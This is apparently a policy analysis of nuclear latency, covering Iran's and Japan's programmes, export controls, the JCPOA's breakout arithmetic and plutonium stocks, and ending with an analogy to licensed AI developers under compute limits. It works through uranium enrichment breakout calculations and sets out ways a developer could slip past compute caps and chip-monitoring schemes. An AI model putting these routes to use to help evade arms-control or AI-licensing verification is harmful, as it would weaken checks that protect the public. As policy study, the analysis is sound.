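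Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in early July 2025, and at the end of that year inspectors still could not verify what had happened to its enriched uranium. A broader military campaign against Iran began in 2026. Bombing can lengthen breakout time by destroying centrifuges, but *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* points out that a state with its own expertise can rebuild within a few years. Iran's breakout time in late 2026 depends on how much of the uranium survived, how many centrifuges it can still run and how much weapons work it had finished. Outsiders cannot reliably establish any of these without inspections.

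*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* treats the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a test of Fuhrmann's theory. It argues that Iran arguably met all three of his conditions and still failed to deter attack. That reading is debatable. Two months before the strikes, Fuhrmann wrote that some American and Israeli officials believed Iran was bent on a bomb, and that this belief ruled out deterrence by proliferation and encouraged calls for an attack. But he also warned that Iran might still deter by delayed attack or doubt, since it could hide and disperse its material. The strikes count against both that warning and his book chapter's argument that operating plants are unattractive targets, partly because bombing them could spread radioactive material.

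His theory is also hard to refute with cases like this. If success depends on whether rivals perceive restraint, anyone can explain an attack afterwards by saying that the rivals didn't perceive it. Mehta and Whitlark's prediction was simpler, and it has proved correct for Iran.

### Compliance, alliance or trust

Japan and Iran differ in too many ways for a comparison of the two to show which difference mattered. Adding Brazil, South Korea and Iraq helps to separate the effects of those differences.

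| State | Safeguards record at the time | American ally | Feared to be seeking a bomb | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2026 | Clean | Yes | By few governments | Tolerated |
| Brazil, 2026 | No breach found | No nuclear guarantee | By few governments | Tolerated |
| South Korea, mid-1970s | No breach found | Yes | By Washington | American pressure against a reprocessing plant |
| Iraq, 1981 | No breach found | No | By Israel | Israel bombed its reactor |
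| Iran, June 2025 | In breach | No | By Israel and some American officials | Israel and the United States bombed its plants |

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor even though Iraq was a treaty member under inspection, and Iraq then spent the next decade trying hard to build a bomb. The United States left the 2015 agreement with Iran while Iran was complying with its limits. South Korea did not get permission to reprocess despite being an American ally. Other countries tolerate Brazil's nuclear program, although Brazil has no American nuclear guarantee and has never accepted the Additional Protocol.

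Fear of a state's intentions is the only column that matches the treatment in all five cases. That supports Fuhrmann's argument, but five chosen cases cannot prove it, and the factors in the other columns influence the fear. Iran's undeclared material gave other governments reason to doubt what Iran said about the rest, while Japan's inspection record gives them little evidence against it. The United States also knows Japanese officials well and could withdraw its protection if Japan started a weapons programme. The study *Atomic Ambiguity* argues that doubt about a latent state's intentions may lead Washington to cooperate with some such states and not others.

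Distrust cannot explain the timing of the attack on Iran. Israel had distrusted Iran since at least 2002, when the Natanz plant became public, yet did not launch a major attack on its nuclear sites for more than twenty years. By 2025 Iran had much more enriched uranium and much less ability to strike back. Whether or not other countries trust Japan, anyone who bombed its Rokkasho plant would risk war with its ally, the United States. Of trust, the alliance and compliance, compliance probably contributed least to the difference in how Japan and Iran were treated, though a serious breach by Japan would quickly damage the other two.

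American protection also lets others use Japan's latency in their own diplomacy. Joe Biden made his "virtually overnight" remark to persuade China's leader, Xi Jinping, to restrain North Korea. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, still names Japan, Germany and the Netherlands as the states best placed to gain from latency. But deterrence by proliferation works only on states that would object to the bomb, and Donald Trump has at times endorsed a Japanese one. If that became American policy, Japan could no longer use the prospect of a bomb to obtain stronger guarantees from Washington.

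### South Korea's bid

South Korea, another American ally with a large nuclear industry, now wants what Japan has. Its case may show whether tolerating one state's latency makes others seek it too.

In the 1970s South Korea tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France and said the plant was for civil use. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, wanted to tell Seoul that the entire security relationship was at stake. The plant was never built, and South Korea's enrichment and reprocessing have stayed at laboratory scale. In 2025 Fuhrmann judged that the country could not make enough material for even one bomb.

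The United States has softened its position. After a summit between Trump and President Lee Jae-myung, the two governments announced in November 2025 that the United States supported a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. The announcement did not authorise a plant. South Korea was not among the three states that Fuhrmann, in August 2026, called best placed.

Permission to enrich would not quickly give South Korea latency on Japan's scale. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* counts eighteen countries that have pursued centrifuge enrichment, seven of them successfully. Those seven took an average of ten years to build a first demonstration plant and fifteen to build a large one. South Korea has a stronger industrial base than many of them and might be faster. The chapter also suggests that a highly industrialised state with no enrichment plant could perhaps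 build a bomb in less than a year if it made this its top national priority. For South Korea, a civil plant would mainly offer a lawful and less conspicuous way to become able to build a bomb quickly.

South Korean supporters of enrichment and reprocessing often ask why their country may not do what Japan does. Japan's example clearly helps their argument, but it is harder to show that it caused the demand. South Korea sought reprocessing before Japan's Tokai plant opened in 1977, at a time when it doubted American protection, and it has similar doubts now. It also has commercial reasons to want its own plants. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, notes that Russia has more than 40 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity and that the United States will ban imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028. Countries are considering building their own plants to protect against a shortage.

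There is little evidence in the longer record that tolerated latency spreads by itself. Fuhrmann and Tkach found that the number of countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants stayed roughly constant from the early 1970s to 2012, even as Japan built up its programme. Controls on the supply of technology, and pressure like Sneider's, probably explain part of that. Whitlark and Mehta (2019) gave reasons to expect latency, which the non-proliferation rules permit, to spread in future.

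If Washington consents to a South Korean plant, it will no longer be able to tell other allies that Japan was a historical exception. The requests that follow will be better evidence than any available now.

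## How have governments tried to limit latency itself?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no limit on latency, so governments that wanted one have had to create it by other means. For example, the United States can withhold consent to a South Korean plant under its own agreement with Seoul. Governments have tried to restrict who owns plants that can make bomb material, who can buy the technology, what customers do with the fuel they buy, how much plutonium a state keeps, and how quickly it could make a bomb's worth of uranium.

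### Taking the plants out of national hands

The most ambitious proposal dates from 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. The State Department asked five consultants, including Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, how the world might control atomic energy. The consultants unanimously concluded in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) that a ban on atomic weapons enforced only by inspection offered no prospect of security. Historians usually call it the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state who oversaw it, and David Lilienthal, the consultants' chairman.

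Some of their reasons were practical. They cited an estimate that guarding against diversion at one enrichment plant of the kind then in use would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. They doubted that good scientists would want such a job, and thought an agency that only inspected would soon know less than the people it was watching. But their main reason was rivalry. As long as nations ran the plants themselves, each would suspect the others of cheating and so have a motive to cheat first.

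The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own uranium mines, enrichment plants, plutonium-producing reactors and the plants that extract plutonium. It would also have a monopoly on research into atomic explosives. Nations and companies could still use radioactive materials in medicine and run reactors that posed little danger. An activity counted as dangerous if it solved any one of the main problems of making a bomb. Under this rule, Japan could not have run a reprocessing plant, even if it accounted for all its plutonium.

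The rule would also have made violations easier to recognise. William Foster's later test for the Non-Proliferation Treaty depends on whether a state's purpose is to acquire a bomb. Under the 1946 plan, anyone other than the Authority who opened a uranium mine would have broken the law, whatever they meant to do with the ore, so other governments could have responded without waiting for evidence of a weapons programme.

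The plan would not have abolished latency. The consultants admitted that the Authority could not defend its plants against their host countries, so they wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among nations. If one country had seized those on its territory, the breakout would have been obvious, and the country would have gained little advantage because others would have had similar ones on theirs.

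Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, adding penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first, while the American plan let the United States keep making them until some later stage. The Soviet Union also objected to losing its veto and to foreign control of its industry. The disagreement over timing was probably enough to defeat the plan, since each side wanted the other to go first. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

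The consultants also relied on the assumption that suppliers could "denature" plutonium, making it unsuitable for bombs but still usable in reactors, although they warned that later discoveries might change this. In 1997 the US Department of Energy judged that reactor-grade plutonium can be used to make a bomb, which leaves much less room for safe plutonium than the consultants had hoped.

Interest in shared ownership revived after Iran's secret enrichment work and the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's black market in centrifuges came to light. ElBaradei appointed a group of experts, whose report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (IAEA, 2005), suggested long-term fuel contracts backed by governments, an IAEA guarantee of supply, the voluntary conversion of national plants to shared ownership, new joint plants, and eventually stronger regional arrangements.

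Two existing companies gave governments models for limiting latency. Urenco shares management and expertise among its British, Dutch and German partners. Eurodif, a French-led company, enriched uranium only in France and supplied it to the foreign partners who had helped pay for the plant, so they got fuel without learning to make it. Eurodif's arrangement limits latency better because its foreign partners had no plant to seize, but it leaves them dependent on the host. Iran bought an indirect stake of about 10 per cent in Eurodif in the 1970s, never received enriched uranium from it, and has since cited this as a reason to enrich for itself. Urenco's arrangement spreads the knowledge needed to enrich. A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, where he worked for a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner, and used them to build Pakistan's programme.

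The experts thought earlier attempts had failed because few governments worried enough about proliferation, the economic benefits were weak, and countries wanted secure supplies and national prestige. They did not expect a compulsory system soon. The most concrete result of this revival is a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which the IAEA owns and opened in 2017. The reserve gives countries one less reason to build an enrichment plant, but it does not restrict those that want one anyway.

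### Refusing to sell

Suppliers can also stop latency from spreading by refusing to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants. In the 1970s France agreed to supply reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, and West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with both enrichment and reprocessing technology. Under pressure, mostly from the United States, they abandoned most of these sales. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export controls.

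Supplier restraint works best on countries that cannot build the technology themselves. It delayed Pakistan's enrichment program but did not stop it, because A. Q. Khan already had the centrifuge designs. It does not affect Japan's enrichment plant, which uses Japanese centrifuges. Carlson says the Nuclear Suppliers Group's controls discourage new enrichment and reprocessing projects but do not rule them out.

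The United States can ask for more than inspection, because countries that want American reactors must sign a cooperation agreement under Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates promised in such an agreement not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. According to the National Law Review's *United States Opens a New Chapter in Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, people often call this condition the "gold standard". This promise limits latency more firmly than inspection does, because any enrichment plant in the Emirates, even an inspected one, would be a breach.

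Saudi Arabia would not accept the same terms. It signed a 30-year agreement with the United States on 22 July 2026, and Trump sent the text to Congress on 24 August. According to War on the Rocks' *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought*, the two countries will first study whether Saudi enrichment makes economic sense and how it would affect proliferation and American interests. Saudi Arabia agreed not to enrich above 5 per cent unless Washington consents after a separate study. The Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* objects that the level could eventually rise to 20 per cent, and that the agreement does not require Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol.

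As of early December 2026, the agreement was due to take effect after 14 December unless both houses of Congress voted against it, and Trump could veto such a vote, according to The Times of Israel's *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces US Senate vote amid Republican concerns*. Trump had also insisted that Saudi Arabia first normalise relations with Israel, although the agreement's text does not require this.

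Saudi leaders have said that they would seek nuclear weapons if Iran acquired them. A Saudi enrichment plant would therefore be a clearer case of possible hedging than most, even if all its uranium were under inspection. Allowing such a plant may also weaken the Emirates' promise not to enrich uranium, because their 2009 agreement with the United States lets them ask for new terms if Washington gives another Middle Eastern state a better deal.

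### Consent to reprocess

A supplier can attach conditions to nuclear fuel that last long after the sale. Under its 1968 agreement with the United States, Japan could not reprocess American-supplied fuel until both governments agreed that safeguards at the plant would be effective. The requirement led to a serious dispute in 1977, when the pilot plant at Tokai was ready to start. President Jimmy Carter had just deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely and wanted other countries to follow. Japan refused to abandon a finished plant that it considered essential to its energy supply.

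In September 1977 the United States and Japan compromised. The Tokai plant could reprocess up to 99 tonnes of spent fuel over two years, while Japan postponed building a facility to convert the separated plutonium to pure plutonium oxide and studied alternatives. Japan then developed a process that mixes the plutonium with uranium, which the Rokkasho plant also uses. The mixture is less convenient for a bomb-maker, but the IAEA estimates that converting it into bomb components would take as long as converting pure plutonium oxide. The compromise therefore made little difference to Japan's breakout time.

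Japan disliked having to negotiate permission repeatedly, and its 1988 cooperation agreement with the United States gave it advance consent to reprocess for an initial term of 30 years. Acton (2015) notes in *A Realistic Approach to Solving Japan's Plutonium Problem* that the only other non-nuclear-weapon states with such consent belonged to Euratom, the European nuclear community. South Korea also asked for consent to reprocess when it renewed its agreement in 2015. According to Carlson, it received assurances of fuel supply, but any enrichment or reprocessing still needed further US consent.

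Once the United States had given Japan advance consent, it could no longer use each request to ask whether Japan needed the plutonium. It had a chance to regain some of that influence when the agreement's initial term ended in July 2018. Acton suggested that the United States extend the agreement if Japan promised to use newly separated plutonium within a fixed time, such as five years, and to keep Rokkasho closed until its fuel factory was ready. Washington let the agreement continue without such a promise. Either country could then end it on six months' notice, but a threat to do so would be hard to believe while Japan remained a close ally with a clean record.

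### Matching plutonium to its use

Japan pledged in 1991 not to separate plutonium that it could not use (Acton 2015, *Wagging the Plutonium Dog*). In 1997 Japan and eight other countries, including all five recognised nuclear-weapon states, completed the Guidelines for the Management of Plutonium. The guidelines call on each country to balance supply and demand and to publish yearly figures on its civil stock. They do not limit the size of a stock or how long plutonium may wait for a reactor, so a government could plan to burn its plutonium in thirty years and still claim that none of it was surplus. The yearly figures that Japan's Cabinet Office compiled from the countries' reports do not include one for China in 2024.

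In *The Basic Principles on Japan's Utilization of Plutonium* (2018), the Japan Atomic Energy Commission said that Japan would reduce its stockpile and that, if operators carried out the Commission's measures, the stock would not rise above its level at the time. The government would approve only as much reprocessing as reactors needed for MOX fuel. Operators would also work to reduce Japan's plutonium in Europe and consider disposing of research plutonium that had no immediate use.

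American pressure probably contributed. The Associated Press (2018) linked a government paper from earlier that month to pressure from Washington, which was trying to persuade North Korea to disarm. Kuperman and Acharya (2018) reported in *Japan's Misguided Plutonium Policy* that China, North Korea and South Korea had all cited Japan's plutonium to justify starting or expanding their own reprocessing.

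The baseline for judging the promise is the stock at the end of 2017, which *Japan's new policy on its plutonium stockpile* (Suzuki and Takubo, 2018) puts at 47.3 tonnes. The table compares it with the Cabinet Office's figures for the end of 2025.

| Place | End of 2017 (tonnes) | End of 2025 (tonnes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 10.5 | 9.9 | −0.6 |
| Britain | 21.2 | 21.7 | +0.5 |
| France | 15.5 | 12.8 | −2.7 |
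| **Total** | **47.3** | **44.4** | **−2.9** |

Japan has kept its promise so far, but its plutonium total has fallen slowly, by about 6 per cent in eight years. That is 0.36 tonnes a year, and at that rate the rest would take about 120 years to use up. Neither Japanese plant was reprocessing spent fuel during the decline, so the rule that output must match demand has not really been tested. The plutonium held in Japan, which matters most for breakout, fell by only 0.6 tonnes.

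The test will come when Rokkasho opens. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission expects Japan's plutonium total to fall to 43.7 tonnes in March 2027 and 43.6 a year later, then rise towards 45.0. It attributes the rise to the years it takes to turn plutonium into fuel and get it to a power station.

That explanation is reasonable for a plant that is already supplying reactors, but it does not explain why Rokkasho must start before its fuel factory is ready. Under Acton's proposed condition, Rokkasho would have to wait, and Japan would avoid separating up to 2 tonnes of plutonium by March 2029. The forecast peak is below the 2017 level, so Japan could break its promise to reduce the stock and still keep its promise not to exceed that level. The government could refuse to approve reprocessing plans, but that would go against the wishes of Aomori, which wants the plant open.

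Kuperman and Acharya proposed that Japan cut the total faster by accepting Britain's offer to take over its plutonium for payment, as Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden had already done. They also recommended disposing of the plutonium in Japan as waste, because more than 6 tonnes was in a form that no Japanese commercial factory could make into fuel and nearly 2 tonnes more was fuel for abandoned breeder reactors. Only disposal would lengthen breakout time much, and only if it left Japan with less than a bomb's worth.

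### Limiting breakout time

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), limited latency more precisely than any other arrangement. American negotiators estimated that Iran needed two to three months to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, and they wanted to lengthen that to about a year. This required limiting several things at once.

Iran agreed to enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges, the IR-1, for ten years. For 15 years it would enrich to no more than 3.67 per cent, keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride gas, and not reprocess spent fuel. It also agreed to redesign a reactor that could have produced weapon-grade plutonium. Carlson points out that the deal also banned or monitored some work on the non-nuclear parts of a bomb, which ordinary safeguards hardly cover.

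The calculation behind the year starts from the number of separative work units (SWU) a bomb requires. A plant takes in feed uranium and divides it into an enriched product and depleted leftovers, called tails. With F, P and T for the masses of feed, product and tails, and f, p and t for the share of uranium-235 in each:

F = P × (p − t) ÷ (f − t), and T = F − P

work = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

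where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

The function V gives a value to uranium at each level of enrichment, so the work is the value that the plant adds. For each kilogram of 90 per cent uranium made from natural uranium (0.711 per cent), with tails at 0.3 per cent, the plant needs about 218 kg of feed and leaves 217 kg of tails. The values are V(0.9) = 1.758, V(0.003) = 5.771 and V(0.00711) = 4.869, which gives:

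1 × 1.758 + 217 × 5.771 − 218 × 4.869 ≈ 193 SWU

(Using unrounded masses matters here, because the answer is a small difference between large numbers.)

The IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235, or 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. Making that much from natural uranium takes about 5,360 SWU (27.8 kg × 193 SWU per kg), close to Carlson's round figure of 5,000.

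Estimates of an IR-1's output vary. At 0.9 SWU a year, 5,060 machines would supply about 4,550 SWU, so Iran would need 14 months if it started from natural uranium. But it could also use its permitted stock. The 300 kg of gas contains about 203 kg of uranium, and enriching that uranium to 3.67 per cent has already taken about 940 SWU. Iran would then have 4,420 SWU left to do:

4,420 ÷ 4,550 ≈ 0.97 years

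This comes to just under 12 months. It would be 10 to 11 months if each machine produced 1 SWU a year, and 14 months at 0.75 SWU.

The cap on Iran's uranium stock mattered as much as the cap on centrifuges. If Iran could have kept unlimited 3.67 per cent uranium, about 840 kg would have been enough for a bomb, and the same 5,060 centrifuges could have enriched it to weapons grade in under four months. Before the deal, Iran had several tonnes of low-enriched uranium and was running about 10,000 centrifuges. The same formula gives about two months for that case, in line with the American estimate.

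### Why a low percentage can be close to a bomb

The table applies the formula to uranium at different enrichment levels. For each level, it shows how much uranium Iran would need for one significant quantity, how much of the total enrichment work would already be done, and how long 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges would take to finish.

| Enrichment | Uranium needed (kg) | Work already done | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
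| Natural (0.711%) | 6,060 | 0% | 14 months |
| 3.67% | 840 | 73% | Under 4 months |
| 5% | 580 | 78% | About 3 months |
| 20% | 130 | 92% | 5 weeks |
| 60% | 42 | 98% | 9 days |
| 90% | 28 | 100% | None |

These times assume that Iran could rearrange its centrifuges without delay and that it would return tails at the natural level to the feed.

Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90 per cent comes early, when the plant has to remove the most uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 20 per cent only four remain, so the centrifuges have far less material left to process. Going from 3.67 to 20 per cent therefore cuts the remaining time to 90 by more than two-thirds. Iran's later move to 60 per cent left almost no enrichment work before 90 per cent.

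Carlson estimates that almost nine-tenths of the enrichment work comes before 5 per cent, compared with 78 per cent in the table. Both can be right, because the share depends on how much uranium a state is willing to waste. If it discarded the tails at 2 per cent when enriching beyond 5 per cent, it would need more low-enriched uranium but only about 830 SWU to finish, and about 88 per cent of the total work would come before 5 per cent. A state in a hurry with a large stock of low-enriched uranium would probably do this.

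The Saudi agreement's 5 per cent limit on enrichment may not keep the kingdom a reasonable distance from a bomb. Without limits on centrifuges and stockpiled uranium, a commercial plant enriching to 5 per cent could be days from producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one.

Detecting a breakout and agreeing on a response would have used up part of the JCPOA's one-year breakout time. The one-year calculation also covered only declared plants. Barack Obama acknowledged in 2015 that breakout time could shrink almost to zero after about 13 years, as the limits expired and Iran installed better centrifuges. The limits held while both sides kept the agreement.

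### Different limits for different states

Japan would not come close to meeting the limit that Iran accepted. The one group of centrifuges now working at Rokkasho has about 33 times the capacity Iran was allowed. Not counting the time needed to reconfigure them, those centrifuges could produce enough uranium for a bomb every 13 days. Japan's plutonium could be used in a bomb even sooner, since it needs no enrichment.

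Many states without nuclear weapons object to this difference in treatment. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", yet in practice suppliers and allies decide which states may have which plants. The 2005 IAEA expert group recorded a growing complaint that the nuclear-weapon states and advanced industrial countries were restricting technology they had promised to share. This resentment makes limits harder to negotiate. Acton found that Iranians arguing over limits on their own programme often compared it with Japan's.

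Defenders of unequal limits reply that it was reasonable to ask more of Iran than of Japan because Iran hid its enrichment work and Japan did not. This justifies the stricter demands on Iran, but it does not explain why the Emirates renounced enrichment in 2009 while Saudi Arabia, whose leaders have talked of acquiring a bomb, may not have to. Nor does it explain why South Korea needs a permission that Japan received in 1988. American interests at the time of each negotiation explain these cases better than the countries' past behavior does.

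Suppliers can also offer benefits such as guaranteed fuel, so that a country loses little by forgoing its own fuel plants. This may satisfy a government that only wants electricity. It is less persuasive to one that fears sanctions, as Iran's experience with Eurodif suggests, and it offers nothing to one that wants latency for its own sake.

The 2005 group answered that any binding rule would have to apply to every country. Countries without nuclear weapons would probably accept one only if the nuclear-weapon states took further steps to disarm and stopped producing material for bombs. A universal rule would meet the objection, but a uniform breakout limit would be very hard to apply to enrichment. By Carlson's figures, even a small commercial plant could make enough uranium for a bomb every day. To comply, governments would have to close the national plants that fuel the world's reactors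 or put them under shared ownership, as the consultants proposed in 1946.

A uniform limit on plutonium would be easier, because ordinary reactors can run without it and few countries still reprocess. Acton's five-year limit on the time between separating plutonium and using it could apply to Japan, France and Russia alike. Japan would then have to slow Rokkasho or burn more MOX fuel, but other governments could no longer cite its example when they refuse limits of their own.

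## What would it mean for a licensed AI developer to be latent?

Governments limit nuclear latency by limiting things that inspectors can weigh or count, such as plutonium and centrifuges. Some of what would bring an AI developer close to a forbidden model can also be weighed or counted, but much of it can't be measured that way.

As in the nuclear case, a licensed AI developer would be latent if it could pass the prohibited threshold quickly, whatever its intent. It would be hedging only if its managers kept that ability on purpose.

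Japan would probably still have to develop the explosive parts of a bomb, but a frontier AI developer would already have what it needs to train a forbidden model, because that takes the same kinds of chips, software and staff as training a permitted one. Under a limit on training compute, the two training runs might differ only in when the developer stops.

### The parts of AI latency

The table compares the things that make a developer latent with separated plutonium.

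| Part | Can inspectors count it? | Can a regulator confine it? | Can a regulator remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | Yes, with some measurement error | Yes, in guarded stores | Yes, by disposal or shipment abroad |
| Chips | Yes, once inspectors find them | Yes, in monitored data centres | Yes, but lawful services go too |
| Weights of a model just under the line | No | Partly, through computer security | Only if no copy survives |
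| Unreleased checkpoints | Only those the developer declares | Partly, through computer security | Only if no copy survives |
| Training methods | No | Partly, through secrecy | No |
| Staff | Roughly | Partly, through bans on some research | No |
| AI systems that speed up research | Only as ordinary models | Only by checking what they work on | Only along with their lawful uses |

Chips are the closest counterpart to plutonium because they are physical, expensive and made by few companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each dual-use good the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Inspectors can also count chips individually, as they count fuel assemblies, without having to estimate how much material is left in the pipes,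 as they do when plutonium is processed in bulk.

Chips are harder to find than nuclear material because they give off no radiation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt to work on AI far beyond human ability. They argue that governments would have to track down chips already sold, because the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the total.

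Ownership is a poor guide to latency for both plutonium and chips. It overstates Japan's latency, because Japan cannot readily use the plutonium it owns in Britain, and understates an AI developer's, because a developer can readily use chips it rents from a cloud company. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* therefore offers a more useful figure than a list of chip owners, since it covers the chips that the largest developers use.

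A model's weights are a file, so a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Stolen plutonium, by contrast, leaves a shortage that may show up in the plant's accounts. Because copying leaves no shortage, a developer also cannot easily prove that it has deleted a model. A licence could require strong security, but according to Belfield, no developer in 2024 met the third of the five security levels defined by the research institute RAND, so none could be expected to stop organised cybercriminals or its own insiders.

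Checkpoints are copies of a model's weights that engineers save during training so that they can resume later. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a campaign in which the developer changed the layout of its training system several times without losing progress. If a licence forbids training beyond some amount of compute, a developer could stop 1 per cent short and keep the checkpoint. It would have obeyed the rule, but would need only the last 1 per cent to break it. William Foster's test for the Non-Proliferation Treaty would catch a state that made parts useful only in a bomb, but it would not catch this developer, because the checkpoint is also a working model that it could sell.

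Training methods and staff are harder to limit. A regulator can forbid certain research, but it cannot make people forget what they have learned. Scher and colleagues think that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research, so governments could check on them through interviews, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers. These checks would help detect a forbidden project, but they would not make the project take longer.

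AI systems that speed up research have no close nuclear counterpart. A model that writes software for customers can also write software for training its successor, so a regulator would have to look at the work itself to stop the second use. Scher and colleagues therefore want a halt before anyone trains a model that can automate much of AI research. After that point, they argue, governments would need more invasive controls, covering how developers run models as well as how they train them.

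### How long a compute limit would hold

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates the compute used in training from the hardware:

training compute = chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Turned round, the formula gives the time a developer would need to reach a limit:

time = limit ÷ (chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)

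Take a developer with 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts often use as a standard unit. Each performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak. At 40 per cent utilisation, the whole fleet performs:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours. Reaching 10²⁶ would take 2.5 million seconds, or about a month.

| Limit on training compute | With 10,000 chips | With 100,000 chips |
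|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 9.5 months | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 years | 9.5 months |

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Belfield describes 10²⁶ FLOP as the level at which governments had begun to require extra scrutiny of training runs by 2024, but had not banned them.

A developer could have 100,000 chips for lawful reasons, such as running a finished model for users, known as inference. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, an online analysis of figures from around 2024, concluded that large AI companies used most of their chips for inference and smaller experiments rather than their largest training runs. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause between two rival countries, treats serving customers, capability research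 and safety research as competing uses of one stock of chips.

The developer decides how to divide its chips between training models and serving customers. If a licence caps the size of training runs but not the number of chips, a developer with more customers has a shorter breakout time, because it has more chips it could switch to training a forbidden model.

The run would take at least seven hours. The developer would need its data and software ready and fast links between its chips, which may be missing if the chips are spread across several data centres. Large runs also fail and restart. If the developer used its whole fleet, its customers would lose their service, which would prompt questions. But with a tenth of the chips, it could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three days.

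A developer without chips would take much longer to break out. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. A ban on large runs makes breakout illegal for a developer that already has the chips, but it doesn't lengthen the time that developer would need.

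Inspectors could monitor chips to tell training from inference, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assesses several ways to do this. Communication patterns between chips in a server may not help, because both activities split work across neighbouring chips. Large training runs stand out because they use thousands of chips for many days, but a government that controlled the whole data centre could break a run into small pieces that look innocent.

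Another method relies on a difference between inference and training. In inference, data pass forwards through the layers of a model, while training also sends corrections backwards. An operator could put the early and late layers on separate chips, and the network between them could allow data to travel only forwards. This would probably require custom equipment, and nobody is sure how easily an operator could cheat it.

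The boundary between training and inference is also becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, which is inference, and the developer adjusts its weights according to how well it did. Beam's developer ran between 3.9 and 5.4 inference chips for every training chip during a campaign of about four weeks on roughly 10,500 chips, so around four-fifths of the chips would have looked to an inspector as though they were serving users.

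This also affects what a compute limit counts. Beam's pretraining, the earlier phase that teaches a model to predict text and other data, took 21.9 days on 6,144 chips. The reinforcement-learning campaign used more than twice as much chip time as pretraining if a regulator counted every chip, but less than half as much if it counted only the training chips. A licence that did not define compute carefully would let a developer choose the smaller number.

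### When the limit concerns capability

A licence could instead forbid a capability, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out AI research without people. This targets the danger more directly but is harder to apply. Belfield notes that developers often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, say that tests for dangerous capabilities miss dangers nobody has thought of. They therefore prefer a compute limit and would use capability tests to adjust it.

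A model can also improve after it has passed its tests. Its developer can train it further, connect it to better tools, or let it use more computation at run time, by reasoning for longer or making many attempts at the same problem. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that a very small amount of extra training can teach a model to use run-time computation well and lead to large gains.

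*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) uses Epoch AI's 2023 estimates to compare gains from run-time computation with gains from training compute. On a mathematics benchmark, making ten times as many attempts improved results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute. On a coding benchmark, a 1,000-fold increase in run-time computation improved results more than a 100-fold increase in training compute.

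These figures fit a simple rule of thumb. If T is the compute used in training and R is the multiple of ordinary run-time computation, then:

equivalent training compute ≈ T × Rᵏ

For the mathematics benchmark, k is about 0.70, because 10 to the power of 0.70 is roughly 5. For the coding benchmark, k is at least 0.67. A developer that stopped training at 10²⁴ FLOP could match a model trained with 10²⁶ by using about 700 times as much run-time computation on the mathematics problems, or at most 1,000 times as much on the coding problems.

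The estimates are old, and they come from tasks where it is fairly easy to pick the right answer from many attempts. The gains also level off, so the rule may fail well before R reaches 700. But *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* also gives a wider estimate, that using 100 to 1,000 times more run-time computation saves a developer about 99 per cent of the training compute.

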